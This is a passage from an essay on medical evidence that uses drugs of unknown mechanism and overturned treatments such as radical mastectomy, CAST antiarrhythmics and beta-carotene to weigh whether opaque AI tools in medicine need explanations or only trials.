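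Lithium levels in the blood are an imperfect guide to what happens in the brain. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*, a 2026 review, puts the brain concentration at about half the blood level, with differences between individuals. Even so, a doctor whose patient starts vomiting and shaking can order a blood test to find out whether lithium is the likely cause. The main unknown is how lithium steadies mood.

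### How many drugs are like this?

US law doesn't require a company to know how its drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the FDA can approve a drug without this knowledge if the drug is safe and has some efficacy. The paper gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example of a drug whose action is still unclear.

In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified every new drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved between 2013 and 2023. They judged the mechanism unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8%) and 12 of the EMA's 424 (3%). They suggest that the FDA may be more willing to accept drugs that nobody fully understands. However, the FDA alone approved 32 of those 49 drugs, and companies don't always apply to both agencies. Lau and Seifert also left out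 drugs that European countries approved through national procedures. The gap may therefore have more to do with which drugs each agency considered than with how strict it was.

Older drugs are harder to count, and estimates of how many are unexplained have tended to fall when checked. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) started from two published estimates, that 7% of approved drugs had no known target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. A drug produces its benefit by binding to a molecule called its target. Of 1,382 drugs in a standard database, 127 had no listed target. The researchers set aside 49 that didn't fit their method, such as creams and diagnostic agents. They used software to compare the remaining 78 with chemicals whose targets were known, then searched the literature. This left 13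 drugs without a plausible target. For most of the other 65, the target had already been published but was missing from the database.

The same work suggests that some accepted mechanisms are wrong. Pharmacologists had thought that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, it had no substantial effect on either, but it bound to dopamine receptors, an established target for treating nausea.

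In *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016) identified targets for 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving about 5% without an identified target. They stress how much judgement this took. For example, the official label for dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, gives its mechanism as unknown. One database listed 18 proteins it might act on, while another listed a single potassium channel.

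About 1% to 8% of drugs have no established target or mechanism, depending on the list and the definition. That small share somewhat weakens the claim that medicine routinely relies on treatments it can't explain. But knowing a drug's target doesn't always explain how the drug works. GSK-3β is a well-documented target of lithium, for example, yet psychiatrists still can't explain how inhibiting it would prevent mania.

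### When experience is enough

Doctors accepted salicin, ether and insulin without randomised trials, and few people think they were wrong to do so. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) argue in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* that such cases are different because the effects were too large for chance or bias to explain.

One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The child's mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. To measure how striking this is, they use a ratio:

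rate ratio = rate of improvement with treatment ÷ rate of improvement without treatment

If the bead had been stuck for two hours, nothing had happened in 720 periods of ten seconds. They can't divide by zero, so they count half an improvement over those two hours, which gives a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440. The chance that the bead would have come out by itself in that ten-second period is 1 in 720. People tend to report successes and forget failures, so they also looked for a series of cases and found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children. They think this is enough to recommend the method.

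A slower treatment can also pass if the condition is stable. When a birthmark that hasn't changed for ten years fades within three months of laser treatment, the rate ratio is (1/3) ÷ (0.5/120) = 80. Treatments for migraine, asthma and depression are harder to judge because these conditions come and go or vary in severity, so patients often improve without treatment.

As a rule of thumb, Glasziou and colleagues suggest trusting an effect without a trial if the rate ratio is above about 10 and the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 1%. They admit that the threshold is a matter of judgement, but it has a sound basis. A useless pill can appear to work if the people who take it smoke less than those who don't. If 20% of the pill-takers and 50% of the others smoke, and 10% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers die over some period, then 5.2% of the pill-takers die and 7% of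 the others, so the pill appears to cut deaths by a quarter. But smoking could not make the pill look ten times better, because even if none of the pill-takers smoked and everyone else did, the death rates would be 4% and 10%, a ratio of only 2.5.

Most modern treatments have effects small enough for this kind of bias to imitate. Glasziou and colleagues mention hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, which misled doctors by appearing beneficial in non-randomised research, with relative risks of about 2. Aspirin for heart attacks also has a modest effect, with death rates in ISIS-2 differing by a factor of only about 1.3. In the 1950s Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, reported that none of about 8,000 men who took aspirin had gone on to have a heart attack. He was right that aspirin helps, but he had no proper comparison group and greatly overestimated the benefit.

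Experience can justify some uses of a drug and not others. Glasziou and colleagues list salicin for acute rheumatism among treatments with dramatic effects. Cade's manic patients may have improved on lithium quickly enough for a doctor to take the result seriously, although a dozen cases is very few. Experience cannot justify using lithium to prevent future episodes, because a patient who stays well for a year on it might have stayed well without it.

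The three treatments that Glasziou and colleagues examine most closely, for the bead, the birthmark and severe heartburn, all have a plausible mechanism. It is easy to see, for example, why blowing behind a bead would push it out. Having a plausible mechanism may make their conclusions seem safer than the ratios alone would. But surgeons had no idea how ether worked when they began using it in the 1840s, and anyone who watched a patient sleep through an amputation could see that it worked without knowing how.

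### Do mechanisms count as evidence?

The founders of evidence-based medicine wanted doctors to rely less on mechanisms. In 1992 a working group led by Gordon Guyatt argued in the journal *JAMA* that doctors needed to understand disease, but that this understanding was not enough to guide treatment. Later rankings of evidence often put reasoning from physiology at the bottom, alongside expert opinion. The body has so many interacting pathways that a drug can do what the theory predicts and still fail to help, and trials have overturned treatments with convincing theories behind them.

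Lithium's history mostly supports this ranking. Cade's theory was a poor guide to whether the drug worked, and researchers needed comparative studies to find out. The ranking is less helpful to a doctor whose patient on lithium needs a diuretic. It would be unethical to run a large trial to see how many such patients are poisoned, and the doctor has good reason to act on what physiologists know about the kidneys.

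In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson give mechanisms a larger role. They argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. A difference between groups may be due to bias or chance, but this is less likely if a known process could have produced it. A mechanism may be real and yet have no overall effect because another process cancels it out, so researchers also have to check what happens to patients.

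Russo and Williamson's thesis is more plausible if it requires only good reason to think that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. If researchers had to know the details, nobody would yet have established that lithium prevents episodes of bipolar disorder, which is hard to believe given the trials. Lithium easily meets the weaker requirement, since it reaches the brain and alters enzymes there. But if a few trials favoured a homeopathic remedy so dilute that none of the original substance remained, doctors would be right to suspect chance or bias, because nothing in the remedy could act. On this reading, the thesis gives doctors a reason to doubt surprising trials, but it doesn't oblige them to explain a drug before prescribing it.

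Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, is more sceptical of mechanistic reasoning. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) argues that such reasoning usually fails because people know only part of the chain between treatment and outcome, or overlook how unpredictably the parts behave. Howick accepts it as evidence when the chain has no serious gaps and the reasoning allows for this unpredictability.

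By this standard, the proposed chain from lithium to GSK-3β to a steadier mood adds little to the case for prescribing the drug, because it is full of gaps. The chain from a thiazide diuretic to lithium poisoning is nearly complete. The diuretic makes the body lose sodium, the kidneys respond by holding on to more sodium and lithium, and the lithium level in the blood rises. Doctors can check for this rise with a blood test, and they are justified in lowering the dose or choosing another drug even if no trial has compared the options.

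Knowing how a treatment works may be most useful after a trial has succeeded, when a doctor has to decide whether the result applies to a patient unlike the participants. In *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018), Veli-Pekka Parkkinen and colleagues argue that applying a result to a new population requires evidence that the relevant mechanisms there are similar enough to those in the trial. They want reviewers to grade this evidence openly, as they already grade trials, so that a plausible story isn't mistaken for an established mechanism.

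Belmaker reasons similarly about carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that psychiatrists use in bipolar disorder. Trials of it are limited, partly because its patent had expired and no company wanted to pay for more. But a large trial found that oxcarbazepine, a close chemical relative, prevented episodes, and Belmaker takes this as support for carbamazepine too. Some researchers insist that every compound needs its own proof. Their objection is reasonable here, because Belmaker's inference assumes that the two drugs prevent episodes in the same way, and nobody knows how either does.

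The same difficulty limits what a doctor can infer about lithium for the eighty-year-old woman with kidney disease, who is unlike most people in the trials. Her doctor knows that she will clear lithium slowly and can work out a lower dose that should produce the usual level in her blood. But nobody understands how lithium acts in an ageing brain, so her doctor cannot work out whether that level will protect her from mania as well as it protected the people in the trials.

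## What happened when medicine trusted theory over trials?

London's essay mentions three treatments that had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be needless or harmful: radical mastectomy, high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer, and vitamin pills for people at risk of lung cancer. Philosophers of medicine often add a fourth, a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

### Radical mastectomy

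In the late nineteenth century, breast cancer usually came back after surgery. Mann (2025), in *ASBrS Keynote Address*, puts the rate of recurrence near the original site at 50–70% in leading European centres. William Halsted, a surgeon in Baltimore, thought the cancer spread outwards from the breast through the surrounding tissue and lymphatic system, reaching other organs last. If so, a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove it all before it reached them.

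Halsted's radical mastectomy removed the breast, chest muscles and armpit lymph nodes in one piece. The results looked excellent. According to *Oncoplastic and reconstructive breast surgery*, local recurrence fell from 60% to 6%. *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence* notes that in 1907 Halsted reported three-year survival of at least 40%, higher than among women who had no surgery. Radical mastectomy remained the standard treatment for more than half a century.

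Surgeons could not tell from those figures whether women needed such a large operation, because nobody had compared it with a smaller one. The American surgeon Bernard Fisher, who suspected that breast cancer often spreads through the body early, began a randomised trial in 1971. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) gives the final results. Of the 1,079 women whose armpit nodes seemed healthy on examination, some had a radical mastectomy and the others had only the breast removed, with or without radiation. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed cancerous, had either the radical operation or the smaller one with radiation.

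Survival did not differ significantly in either group of women. After the least extensive treatment, removal of the breast without radiation, the death rate was 1.03 times that after radical mastectomy. The confidence interval was 0.87 to 1.23, so the trial could have missed a survival difference of a few percentage points.

Fisher's trial also tested Halsted's theory. Of the women who had their nodes removed, 44.6% had cancer in those nodes. The operations were assigned at random, so a similar share of the other women presumably kept cancerous nodes. Yet only 18.5% of those who had neither node surgery nor radiation later needed an operation for cancer in the armpit, and as a group they lived about as long as the others. If Halsted had been right, the cancer left behind should have killed many of them.

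Fisher began a second trial in 1976. According to *The History of Early Breast Cancer Treatment*, it showed that removing only the lump and giving radiation worked as well as removing the breast. Umberto Veronesi ran a similar trial in Europe, and surgeons gradually adopted the smaller operation.

The radical operation did reduce local recurrence, which misled surgeons into assuming that women would live longer as a result. However, in 2005 the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group pooled dozens of trials and estimated that treatment prevents about one breast cancer death over the next 15 years for every four local recurrences it prevents. Halsted's theory therefore contained some truth, but not enough to justify the operation.

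### High-dose chemotherapy

In the 1980s, cancer doctors had laboratory and clinical evidence that larger doses of certain drugs shrank more tumours. The main limit on doses was damage to the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors could give a dose that would otherwise be fatal if they stored some of the patient's own marrow or stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards.

Marrow transplants already worked for blood cancers, but Testing Treatments, a website on fair tests of medical care, points out that in those cases the cancer was in the marrow that doctors were replacing. In breast cancer, the transplant only allowed patients to survive the drugs, and as many as five in every hundred died of the treatment.

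Early studies without randomisation suggested that women with breast cancer lived longer after high-dose chemotherapy with a transplant of their own bone marrow or stem cells. Use of the procedure for breast cancer in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995, according to *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Berry, Ueno and colleagues, 2011). *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (Mello and Brennan, 2001) reports that more than 41,000 patients had it in the 1990s, while *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* (Oncology NEWS International) gives a figure of about 30,000.

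The treatment's popularity made it harder to test. Researchers started randomised trials in the early 1990s but struggled to recruit patients. A woman who believed that a transplant might cure her had little reason to join a study that might assign her to ordinary chemotherapy.

Two trials from Johannesburg then seemed to confirm the theory. Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist at the University of the Witwatersrand, reported in 1995 that high doses helped women whose cancer had spread, and in 1999 that they helped women at high risk of a relapse. American researchers went to Johannesburg to audit the trials. Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge (2001) report in *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa* that the auditors received records for only 58 of the 154 women in the 1999 trial, and that all 58 seemed to have had high-dose treatment. The auditors found no sign of an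 acceptable method of randomisation.

The 1995 trial was no better. *An On-Site Audit of the South African Trial of High-Dose Chemotherapy* (Weiss, Gill and Hudis, 2001) reports that a search through more than 15,000 sets of hospital records found only 61 of the 90 women in the trial. Only 25 of the 61 appeared to have received their assigned treatment at about the right time, and 22 of those had the high dose, so there was almost no comparison group. Bezwoda admitted misconduct in the later trial, and the university dismissed him.

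Berry and colleagues pooled the individual records of 866 women from six other randomised trials. Median survival was 2.16 years for women on high doses and 2.02 years for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. High doses delayed the growth of the cancer, from a median of 8.3 months to 11.0. They conclude that any effect on survival was small, and they found no group of patients who clearly benefited. Doctors had largely stopped using the treatment for breast cancer years earlier, after the first trial results came out.

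The early studies were probably misleading because of how patients were chosen. Hospitals offered a transplant to women who were fit enough to survive it, often after ordinary chemotherapy had shrunk their tumours. Such women tend to live longer whatever treatment they get next. In five of the six trials that Berry and colleagues pooled, researchers addressed this by giving every woman ordinary chemotherapy first and randomising only those who responded.

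The fraud shows that a study described as a randomised trial may not be one. Large trials offer some protection because they don't depend on one investigator. Fisher's second trial also contained false data, because the Montreal surgeon Roger Poisson had altered records so that ineligible women could take part. But Poisson's patients were a minority, and Fisher's group reached the same conclusion after leaving them out.

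### Drugs that calmed the heart

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and cardiologists thought the beats could trigger a fatal heart rhythm. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent sudden death, although no trial had shown that they did.

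The doctors were relying on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, such as how long they live or how they feel. Here, a fall in extra beats stood in for a fall in deaths. Surrogates make trials quicker and cheaper, and some are reliable. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it has no immediate benefit for a patient, but many trials have shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

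The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Researchers first tested the drugs on each volunteer. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients were then randomised to the drug or a placebo. So the treatment had already done what the theory required in every patient being compared.

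The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
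| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a difference of nearly five deaths per hundred people treated. The final report describes the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown. Doctors stopped using the drugs for such patients without waiting to learn the mechanism.

Flecainide now carries a boxed warning, the strongest kind on an American label, about its use in patients who have had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have overreacted by avoiding the drug in people with kinds of heart disease that CAST didn't study.

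An earlier trial had contained a warning. In 1980, A. J. Cowley and colleagues gave a related drug, lorcainide, or a placebo to 95 people with suspected heart attacks. As *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died by the sixth week, against one of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients the researchers could still examine, 8% of those on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, against 38% of those on placebo. The drug looked good partly because this comparison left out the patients who had died. Cowley and colleagues put the deaths down to chance and published the results only in 1993.

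Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) counts the antiarrhythmic drugs among the useless or harmful treatments that doctors adopted because they had misidentified the mechanism. Parkkinen and colleagues think doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms, since they had little reason to expect that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths.

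*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises Bennett Holman's account, which blames the drug industry. Bernard Lown, a leading cardiologist, believed that extra heartbeats could cause sudden death but had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and drug companies later held a conference to decide what evidence a new drug would need. Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel and had company support, did not let critics of the theory get a proper hearing. The conference accepted suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence, and the companies then promoted the drugs heavily. If Holman is right, many experts doubted the theory, but company funding kept their doubts from being heard.

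These explanations can all be true. The theory had a gap, better attention to mechanisms might have exposed it, and companies had a reason not to look for it. The trial was no less necessary, because the doubters could not prove their case without it.

Regulators still depend on surrogates. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 times between 1992 and 2019 that the FDA approved a cancer drug based on one. About a third of these approvals were the first to use that surrogate in that type of cancer, often with little or no evidence that it predicted survival.

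### When theory and association agree

Looking at what happens to large numbers of people, instead of trusting theories, does not always prevent these mistakes. It failed with beta-carotene, an orange pigment in fruit and vegetables that the body turns into vitamin A.

Beta-carotene is an antioxidant, so in theory it might protect cells from damage that leads to cancer. A lot of data supported this theory. People who ate more fruit and vegetables, and people with more beta-carotene in their blood, had lower rates of lung cancer, according to *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (1996). Many people took supplements hoping to prevent disease.

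The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) enrolled 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos-exposed workers. Half took beta-carotene and vitamin A every day, and half took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early. *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* reports that after an average of four years, lung cancer was 28% more common in the supplement group and deaths from all causes were 17% more common. Each year, there were about six new lung cancers for every thousand people on the supplements, compared with between four and five on placebo. A Finnish trial in 29,133 male smokers also found more lung cancer among those who took beta-carotene. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on prevention, now recommends against taking beta-carotene to prevent cancer or heart disease.

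The association was real, and it appeared even in the Finnish trial. Michelle Holick and colleagues (2002) compared the men by how much beta-carotene they had in their blood before they took any pills. Men in the top fifth later had about 20% less lung cancer than men in the bottom fifth, perhaps because they ate better or smoked less heavily, but raising the level with a pill did not lower the risk.

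Hormone replacement therapy followed the same pattern. One study Howick describes compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women on hormones had lower death rates from everything except cancer. There was also a mechanism, because oestrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and seemed to make clots less likely. Doctors prescribed hormones widely, partly to protect women's hearts.

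In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, reported on a pill that combined oestrogen with a second hormone. For every 10,000 women who took it for a year, there were seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers than among women on placebo. Women taking the pill also had fewer hip fractures, and overall death rates were about the same in both groups. Prescriptions fell sharply after the results came out.

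Howick notes that in the earlier research, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can't protect anyone from murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, such as wealth or where they lived. Researchers had adjusted for some differences, like smoking, but they could not adjust for those they hadn't measured.

Some researchers still think hormones protect the heart if women start them in their fifties, and most women in the trial were older than that. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on hormone labels. Even if hormones do protect women who start them in their fifties, doctors were wrong to assume that the benefit applied to women of any age.

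These two cases support London's warning against treating a model's associations as causes. A model trained on the Finnish men could have used their beta-carotene levels to predict, correctly, who was less likely to get lung cancer. A doctor might have used its predictions to decide whom to screen. But a doctor who gave a high-risk man beta-carotene because the model linked low levels to cancer would have raised his risk further. The history therefore doesn't support trusting an opaque model because it has found a pattern in a lot of data. Doctors had such patterns in both cases, and plausible explanations as well.

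### The cure that the navy lost

Scurvy is the strongest example for the opposing view. Sailors who developed it on long voyages bled from the gums, their old wounds reopened, and many died. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, including cider, vinegar, seawater, and oranges and lemons. After six days, one of the two men who ate the fruit was fit for duty, and the other had recovered more than anyone given a different remedy.

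Nobody knew why the fruit worked. Lind recommended boiling the juice down to preserve it, which destroys much of the vitamin C. But in 1795 the Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from its ships. Up to this point the story resembles that of lithium, because people could use a treatment that worked before they understood its mechanism.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. People used the two names loosely, and many doctors thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so the change seemed harmless. Any harm went unnoticed for a time because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews got fresh food before they could fall ill.

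The lime juice failed on longer journeys. Dozens of men on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 developed scurvy despite carrying lime juice. Some doctors concluded that citrus had never been the cure, and by the end of the century a popular theory was that poisons in badly preserved meat caused scurvy. Polar explorers were still getting scurvy in the early 1900s. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London tested lemon and lime juice on guinea pigs and monkeys. Fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as protective as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was almost useless. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s.

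If the navy had known that a particular substance in lemons prevented scurvy, it could have measured how much of that substance limes contained. Evidence that lemon juice works doesn't establish that a slightly different product will, so somebody has to decide whether the two are similar enough. The navy didn't know the mechanism and guessed wrongly about which properties mattered.

Still, the case doesn't show that theory is better than testing, because the navy could also have discovered the problem by comparing limes with lemons at sea. The theory that acid cured scurvy made limes look like a safe substitute, and the theory that bad meat caused it later helped to discredit a cure that worked. Knowing the true mechanism would have helped a great deal, but believing a false one did more harm than admitting ignorance would have.

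### How often does this happen?

Some researchers have tried to count how often well-supported treatments fail, which a collection of disasters can't show. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) checked more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and identified 396 reversals.

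The 40% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers mostly test established practices that somebody already doubts, and editors at leading journals favor surprising results. Nobody runs trials of practices like setting a broken leg, whose benefit is clear. The counts also mix practices based on theory with others based on association, habit or earlier trials. They show that when researchers properly test a doubtful practice, it fails about as often as it passes.

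A study by John Ioannidis (2005) better separates randomised from non-randomised evidence. Ioannidis took 45 famous medical studies that had reported an effective treatment and looked for later research that was larger or better controlled. For five of the six non-randomised studies, later research contradicted the result or found a weaker effect. The same happened to nine of the 39 randomised trials. Six studies is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with what happened to beta-carotene and hormones. The nine trials also show that a single randomised trial can mislead.

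On average, studies without randomisation are more reliable than these examples suggest. A 2014 review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, compared the results of such studies with those of randomised trials on the same questions and found little difference overall. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the evidence for that particular treatment is wrong. On the whole, trials have been a more reliable guide than either association or theory.

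Drug development provides the clearest test of theory, because companies record their failures. Almost every drug that reaches human testing has a theory behind it and encouraging results in the laboratory. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, followed nearly 10,000 development programmes from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52% passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, 28.9% of those then passed phase II, which looks for early signs of benefit, and 57.8% of those passed phase III. Regulators approved 90.6% of the remaining applications. Multiplying these gives the overall chance of success:

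0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About 8% of the drugs that entered human testing reached the market, slightly fewer than in the older figures that London cites. The data company Norstella put the rate lower in 2024, at 6.7%. By the trade group's numbers, a drug that has just passed its first safety tests has about a 15% chance of approval. If doctors had prescribed every such drug because the theory behind it was good, they would mostly have prescribed drugs that later failed.

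Not all of these failures show that a theory was false. Richard Harrison (2016) examined the reasons companies gave for failures in phase II and III trials between 2013 and 2015. About half were due to a lack of benefit and a quarter to safety, and most of the rest were business decisions.

Some theories are much more likely than others to lead to a working drug. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) compared drugs whose targets had support from human genetics with drugs whose targets did not. Genetic support means, for example, that people born with a less active version of the target tend to get the disease less often. Drugs with this support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Knowing a disease's causes therefore helps researchers choose what to test, but it doesn't replace the test, since most drugs with genetic support still fail.

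### What chosen cases can prove

CAST and the mastectomy trials show that a treatment can have a plausible mechanism and the agreement of experts and still be unsafe to adopt. They can't show how often such reasoning fails, because people remember these treatments for how badly they failed. Historians rarely write about the times a doctor reasoned from physiology, lowered a dose and avoided a poisoning.

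Howick also admits that it is circular to argue that trials are better than theory by listing cases in which they disagreed, if the trial is the only reason to think the theory was wrong. Howick answers that there are sometimes independent grounds for believing the trial, such as the murder rates in the hormone research. Fisher's trial offers similar grounds, because the untreated lymph nodes did not behave as Halsted's theory predicted.

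Hindsight also makes it easy to interpret these cases to fit a position. In *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman (2023) note that Howick, Parkkinen and Holman all find support in the antiarrhythmic drugs, and they treat this as a reason to distrust arguments from finished cases. Sung and Holman want philosophers to commit to a position before the outcome is known, and they propose aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, as a test.

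Like lecanemab, aducanumab clears amyloid from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing. A later analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. Biogen argued that the evidence of mechanism supported the favourable result. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, against the advice of its advisory committee, on condition that Biogen run another trial to confirm the benefit. Sung and Holman predicted that the drug would probably have to be withdrawn.

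Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, but said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It ended the confirmatory trial before there was a result, so it is still unknown whether the drug helped patients.

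## Is an AI recommendation enough like a drug?

Doctors don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they usually know why a particular patient should take it. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, uses this difference to reply to London. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that the patient has severe mood swings, has probably read a summary of the trials, and can look up how often the drug worked and what sort of people took part. An opaque tool may give a probability that its recommended treatment will succeed, but nobody can say which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Chan concludes that prescribing lithium is a poor precedent for using black boxes, because the doctor is ignorant only of how the drug works.

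Chan thinks even a list of the factors behind a recommendation would be only a first step towards explaining it. The doctor should also be able to say what would have changed the decision. For example, a doctor might decide against lithium because the trials included very few people of the patient's age or ethnic group, and the patient or a colleague could question that reason. Doctors can't say what would have changed an opaque tool's recommendation, even if its developers publish the ages of the patients in its training data, because they don't know how much weight, if any, the model gave to age.

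One reply is that the doctor can look up the trials of whatever the tool recommends. If it suggests lithium, the doctor can read the lithium trials, check that the patient resembles the participants, and prescribe the drug for the usual reasons. Chan accepts this but says that the tool is then only a "co-pilot" that prompts the doctor to consider a treatment, as a spellchecker draws a writer's attention to a word, and has no authority of its own. Chan allows this use, and would also allow black boxes for patients so ill that they have little to lose. Otherwise, Chan argues, doctors should not rely on a recommendation that they can't confirm independently.

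This rule gives up some of what makes AI attractive. A tool might combine data from many sources and suggest a drug that nobody has tried for the patient's illness. The published trials of that drug would be about some other illness. If the two illnesses are similar enough for the doctor to see that the drug should work, the doctor is again using the tool as a prompt. If they aren't, Chan thinks the doctor would not be confident enough to recommend the drug.

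Chan is right to be wary here, but the main problem is that nobody has tested the drug for that illness, not that the suggestion is opaque. The Validation View therefore wouldn't support prescribing it either. A good explanation would make the suggestion a promising hypothesis, but most such hypotheses about drugs fail in trials.

Chan's objection is weaker if researchers have tested the tool itself. Suppose they randomise patients with mood disorders to usual care or to the drug an opaque tool picks, and the tool group has fewer relapses. A doctor would then know who took part in the trial, whether a new patient met its entry criteria, and how much better the tool group did. Doctors know much the same about lithium, except that here the treatment tested is following the tool's recommendation. The reasons for prescribing lithium are also fairly crude, since the BALANCE trial found no clinical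 features that predicted who would respond.

Chan discusses trials of the treatments that a tool recommends, but not trials of following the tool's advice. The objection therefore has less force against the ECG alert from Taiwan, because researchers did test the effect of following its advice. A physician who ignored every alert that an examination couldn't confirm might lose much of the benefit, because the tool may be most useful when it detects a risk that doctors would miss. A successful trial doesn't answer Chan's other objections, which are about what doctors owe their patients.

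Some opponents of an explanation requirement compare AI to an MRI scanner instead of a drug, since doctors rely on scanners without being able to explain how they work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports this comparison and sides with those who doubt that explanations are necessary, partly because a tool's output is only one part of a doctor's assessment. Chan replies that a doctor who diagnoses a tumour from a scan can see the tumour. This is a good reply, because a scanner gives the doctor an image to interpret, while an opaque tool gives only the interpretation. MRI is also opaque only to its users, since physicists and engineers understand how it works.

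### What an analogy can prove

London's argument relies on drugs and machine learning models being opaque in similar ways. Trials can establish whether drugs work, but they may not be able to do the same for AI tools.

Ratti and Zuchowski deny that the resemblance proves this. In a revised version of their paper, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), they compare such reasoning to an argument that the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets might be inhabited because they resemble the Earth in several ways. Such an argument works only if the shared features are responsible for the one being inferred. Opacity isn't what makes trials the right test for drugs, so we can't assume that trials will work equally well for AI just because it is opaque too.

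Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison is still useful as a "generative" analogy, one that suggests a way of doing research. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. DNA has a four-letter alphabet and proteins have a twenty-letter one, so Gamow asked how a message in one could specify a message in the other. The analogy gave biologists fruitful methods to try, though it didn't prove anything about cells. Lord Kelvin's comparison of atoms to vortices also suggested a line of research, but physicists eventually abandoned it.

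On this interpretation, the success of drug trials is a reason to try to build comparable evidence for AI, but not a reason to think that the evidence will be good enough. Defenders of the Validation View therefore need to do more than cite lithium and aspirin. They also have to say what would serve the same purposes for an AI tool as dose-finding, trials and labels do for a drug. Ratti and Zuchowski warned in their earlier version that researchers could not transfer the methods directly.

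### A drug together with its conditions of use

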